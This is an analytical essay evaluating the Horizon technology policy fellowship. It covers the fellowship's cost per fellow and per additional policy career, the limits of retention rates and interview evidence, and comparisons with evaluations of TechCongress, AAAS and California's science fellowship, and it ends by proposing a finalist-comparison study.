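Open Philanthropy wanted the fellowship partly to let people test their fit for policy work. If it is a real test, some fellows should decide to go back to the laboratory, which would be a useful result for them. If nobody leaves policy work, most fellows were probably fairly sure of their choice before they applied.

Some fellows would have worked in policy without the fellowship. In a retention rate, a fellow who had already worked for a federal agency counts the same as a machine learning engineer who had never met a congressional staffer.

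Retention is also a weak measure of the quality of fellows' work. A fellow who keeps a job for ten years raises the retention rate even if their work is mediocre, and one who returns to industry lowers it even if they first fixed a bad clause in a bill. Job offers from hosts are better evidence of good work, and Horizon could publish their number separately.

It is even harder to tell whether policy improved, because people disagree about what counts as an improvement. Supporters and opponents of licensing for advanced AI would disagree about whether a fellow who helped pass a licensing law had done good. The achievements that disappointed Dickens, the donor worried about existential risk, might have pleased someone who thinks the risk is exaggerated.

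### How Founders Pledge reached its judgement

Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to its members as one of the best bets for supporting emerging technology talent. It interviewed several current and former fellows and several other people in policy. Every fellow it interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all of them planned to continue. Founders Pledge still wrote that it was "too early to confidently evaluate" the fellowship's effect on careers.

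Interviews are a good way to find out how a programme helps and whether something has gone badly wrong. If hosts had been giving fellows only clerical work, a few frank conversations would probably have revealed it. Interviews are much worse for estimating how many people would have entered policy anyway. A fellow whose decision Horizon "meaningfully" affected might otherwise never have left laboratory research, or might have moved to Washington six months later.

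The fellows also had reasons to speak well of Horizon, which had found them jobs and was still paying the current fellows. Founders Pledge does not explain how it chose its interviewees or mention speaking to rejected applicants, who could have described what happened to them without a fellowship.

Founders Pledge also calls Horizon's work "highly scalable," meaning that more money would produce more results. This is doubtful for the fellowship itself, because a lack of staff has limited Horizon more than a lack of money. An extra donation may have gone into reserves, at least for a while.

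### What a fellow costs

The first class cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow. Open Philanthropy does not break the sum down, but the pay it advertised for the next class gives an idea of how the money was spent.

Including every allowance, a year's pay was $126,000 for a fellow and $91,000 for a junior fellow. At those rates, eleven fellows and four junior fellows would have cost $1.75 million for a year. The real figure was probably lower, since junior fellows started with only six months and some people would not have needed money to move. It could have been higher if the first class had higher pay rates or if Open Philanthropy gave some fellows raises, as its rules for the next class allowed.

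That leaves about $1.12 million, or 39 percent of the total. It paid for grants to host organisations, and presumably also for training, the consultants who ran the programme, and perhaps some second terms. A second year for all eleven fellows would have cost about $1.35 million at the same rates, which is more than the amount left. If the grant covered five second years and every fellow stayed at least one year, it paid for 20 years of work at about $143,000 a year.

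Horizon's later spending suggests a similar cost per fellow. It spent about $9.5 million in 2023 and 2024, when roughly 50 fellows joined, or about $189,000 per fellow. The match is partly luck, because the total includes grants to other organisations and a careers website but leaves out the part of the 2024 class's pay that came in 2025. None of these estimates includes the time host offices spent supervising fellows.

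### The cost of an additional career

A donor who wants more people in policy should care about the cost of each additional policy career, meaning one that would not have happened without the fellowship. We count these careers by subtracting the fellows who would have had policy careers anyway from those who have one now. The table divides Open Philanthropy's cost for the first class by that count.

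| Would have entered policy anyway | Additional careers if all 15 stay | Cost of each | Additional careers if 90 percent stay | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 12 | $239,000 | 10.5 | $273,000 |
| 50 percent | 7.5 | $383,000 | 6 | $478,000 |
| 80 percent | 3 | $957,000 | 1.5 | $1,913,000 |

Horizon could report 90 percent retention in both the top and bottom rows, but an additional career costs seven times as much in the bottom one. Not knowing how many fellows would have entered policy anyway matters much more than doubts about what the $1.12 million paid for.

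The table understates the fellowship's value by leaving out the work fellows do during their placements. If a fellow does $126,000 worth of work for a Senate office in a year, that work alone justifies most of the spending, whatever career the fellow chooses later. The table also leaves out the benefit of bringing someone to Washington five years sooner than they would otherwise have come. On the other hand, it counts every additional career as equally valuable, whether it lasts two years or thirty.

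### Fellows compared with finalists

Research on other fellowships gives some idea of which row is realistic. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compared fellows from four US public service programmes with finalists who did not become fellows. The programmes were Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the federal government's Presidential Management Fellows Program. The study covered 2,141 people in 17 classes and took their job histories from public professional profiles.

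Finalists are a sensible comparison group because they also wanted the fellowship and had passed most of the selection process. They may still differ from fellows, so the researchers compared how each group changed over time. Suppose 20 percent of fellows and 15 percent of finalists worked in government before applying, and 70 percent and 35 percent did so afterwards. The share rose by 50 percentage points among fellows and 20 among finalists, so the estimated effect would be 30 points. This method removes differences between the groups that stay constant over time, but not those that appear later, such as finalists losing interest in government after a rejection.

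The real estimate was also 30 percentage points in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years from the start of the programme. Linos and colleagues also found that 57 percent of the finalists worked in government at some point afterwards, which means that many motivated people enter government by another route.

If Horizon's fellowship had the same 30-point effect, each additional person in government the following year would cost about $638,000. This is a rough estimate. The study counted government jobs, while Horizon also counts jobs at think tanks. Some of the four programmes may have an advantage over Horizon because agencies can hire their fellows directly at the end. Horizon's fellows may also have better-paid alternatives in industry, in which case fewer of them would have entered policy without the fellowship.

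The Trump administration has since dismantled the Presidential Management Fellows Program, another way into government, as Linos discussed in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School. With fewer alternatives, a Horizon fellowship could make more difference than it did in 2022, but the effect could also fade faster if agencies can't keep its fellows.

### Evaluations of older fellowships

Evaluations of AAAS, TechCongress and the California fellowship look more closely at fellows' work, but they rely mostly on the opinions of people involved.

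Host offices at USAID could fill in an optional survey at the end of each year. In 2020–21 they gave fellows an average of 4.79 out of 5 for having a meaningful impact on the office's work, and 4.82 for doing valuable tasks that would otherwise have gone undone. The lowest average, 4.46, was for the value of the fellow's specific scientific field. A capable generalist may have been nearly as useful to some of these offices as a specialist.

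Only one office answered the survey in 2018–19, when USAID had 27 fellows under the contract. Fourteen offices answered the next year and 28 the year after. Offices that were happy with their fellows were probably more likely to reply. The fellows' comments were more mixed. Many praised their mentors, but one described an office as "particularly toxic," and another thought their team had used fellows as a "stop-gap" because it was easier than hiring employees. A fellow used this way fills a vacancy but doesn't necessarily bring expertise that a regular employee would have lacked.

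USAID, however, paid for its fellows' stipends and travel and hired some of them permanently. Spending its own money on fellows is better evidence that an agency values them than ticking "strongly agree." Horizon's hosts get their fellows free, so their willingness to take more is weaker evidence that they value them.

Evaluations of the California programme addressed more useful questions. Its first large funder, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, required regular evaluations by outside consultants over the programme's first decade. The consultants tried to find out whether fellows' technical advice had affected whether bills were approved, improved or rejected. They interviewed fellows, legislative staff and people who ran the programme, read its files and watched selection interviews.

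In a survey after the first decade, 89 percent of 67 former fellows reported that their office had changed course after they corrected a technical misunderstanding. More than half said this happened weekly or monthly. Alberts and colleagues present the result as a sign of the programme's value, and it at least concerns what fellows did rather than how satisfied they were. But people tend to remember the times their advice was taken, and a supervisor might explain the change differently.

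California's legislature later put $31.5 million into the programme over three rounds, most of it for a permanent endowment, although legislators had once told organisers that they didn't need scientists. The state had a budget surplus at the time, which made the decision easier.

David Shorr, an outside policy expert, evaluated TechCongress in 2018 with funding from the Ford Foundation, one of TechCongress's donors. According to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*, the main conclusion was that TechCongress still had to persuade lawmakers to see technical staff as a necessity rather than a luxury. By that standard, permanent jobs are a better measure of success than requests for free fellows.

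Travis Moore, TechCongress's founder, had come to a similar view by 2023. Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a profile of TechCongress by another of its donors, reports his estimate that a technologist achieves three times as much each year in Congress as in the year before. At that rate, someone who stays four years achieves 40 times as much in total as someone who leaves after one. Moore gave no data for the multiplier, and it can't hold for long, but even a much smaller one would make retention very important.

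Moore estimated that Congress needed about 60 technologists on staff and wanted to reach that number by 2026. It had just under 30 in 2023. At the end of 2025, TechCongress counted 35 alumni who had become staffers, so its alumni alone were well short of the target. Outsiders can see the shortfall because Moore published the target in advance.

His other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that the Senate Judiciary Committee held four technology hearings in the two years before Mark Zuckerberg testified in 2018, and 11 between January and autumn 2023. But ChatGPT had come out by then, and Congress would have held more technology hearings with or without fellows. TechCongress also credits fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a law that hundreds of members voted for. A fellow may have done a lot for it, but we can't tell from a list of achievements whether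 it would have passed anyway.

### A better test for Horizon

Horizon could copy the comparison with finalists fairly cheaply. Most offers for the 2027 class are due to have gone out by now, so it should have a list of people who nearly got in. It could look up the public job histories of the fellows and of those people every year until 2032, and report government, think tank and company jobs separately. It should publish its definitions before it sees the results. An outside researcher should do the counting, since Horizon would be tempted to classify doubtful cases in its own favour.

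One class is too small to measure the fellowship's effect precisely. Suppose that, of 35 fellows and 35 near misses, 90 percent of the fellows and 60 percent of the near misses end up in policy. The estimated difference is 30 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. Three classes of the same size would reduce the margin to about 11 points, which is enough to tell a large effect from none, but a true difference of 10 points could still easily go undetected.

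Near misses may also be somewhat weaker candidates, which would make the fellowship look better than it is. Horizon could avoid this by drawing lots among applicants it can hardly tell apart, for example to fill its last ten places from 20 such applicants. It would lose little, because its judgement is least reliable in such close cases. But ten people a year is a very small experiment, and a donor or an applicant might object to a lottery for a $130,000 job.

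Some of the rejected applicants will join TechCongress or Horizon's own Career Accelerator. The comparison would then measure what the fellowship adds to the other help available, which is useful to a donor deciding whether to fund it. It would not measure the value of all of Horizon's work, or account for cases in which a fellow takes a permanent job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have got.

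Job histories can't show whether fellows did good work, so Horizon would also need to survey host offices. It could ask each office to describe a decision that changed because of the fellow's advice, and to say whether it would have paid half the fellow's salary. A second person in the office should answer without seeing the supervisor's response. Horizon would need answers from nearly every host, including those whose fellows left early.

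Most Horizon fellows get several offers, so many offices that want a fellow end up without one. These offices are a natural comparison group for the offices that got one. A year later, a researcher could ask both groups who handles AI and whether they have hired anyone with technical training. However, the offices that fellows turned down may have been less attractive or less active on technology to begin with, and busy aides may not reply. Some of the best examples of a fellow's influence will also be confidential, since an office may not want to admit that a fellow stopped it from introducing a bad bill.
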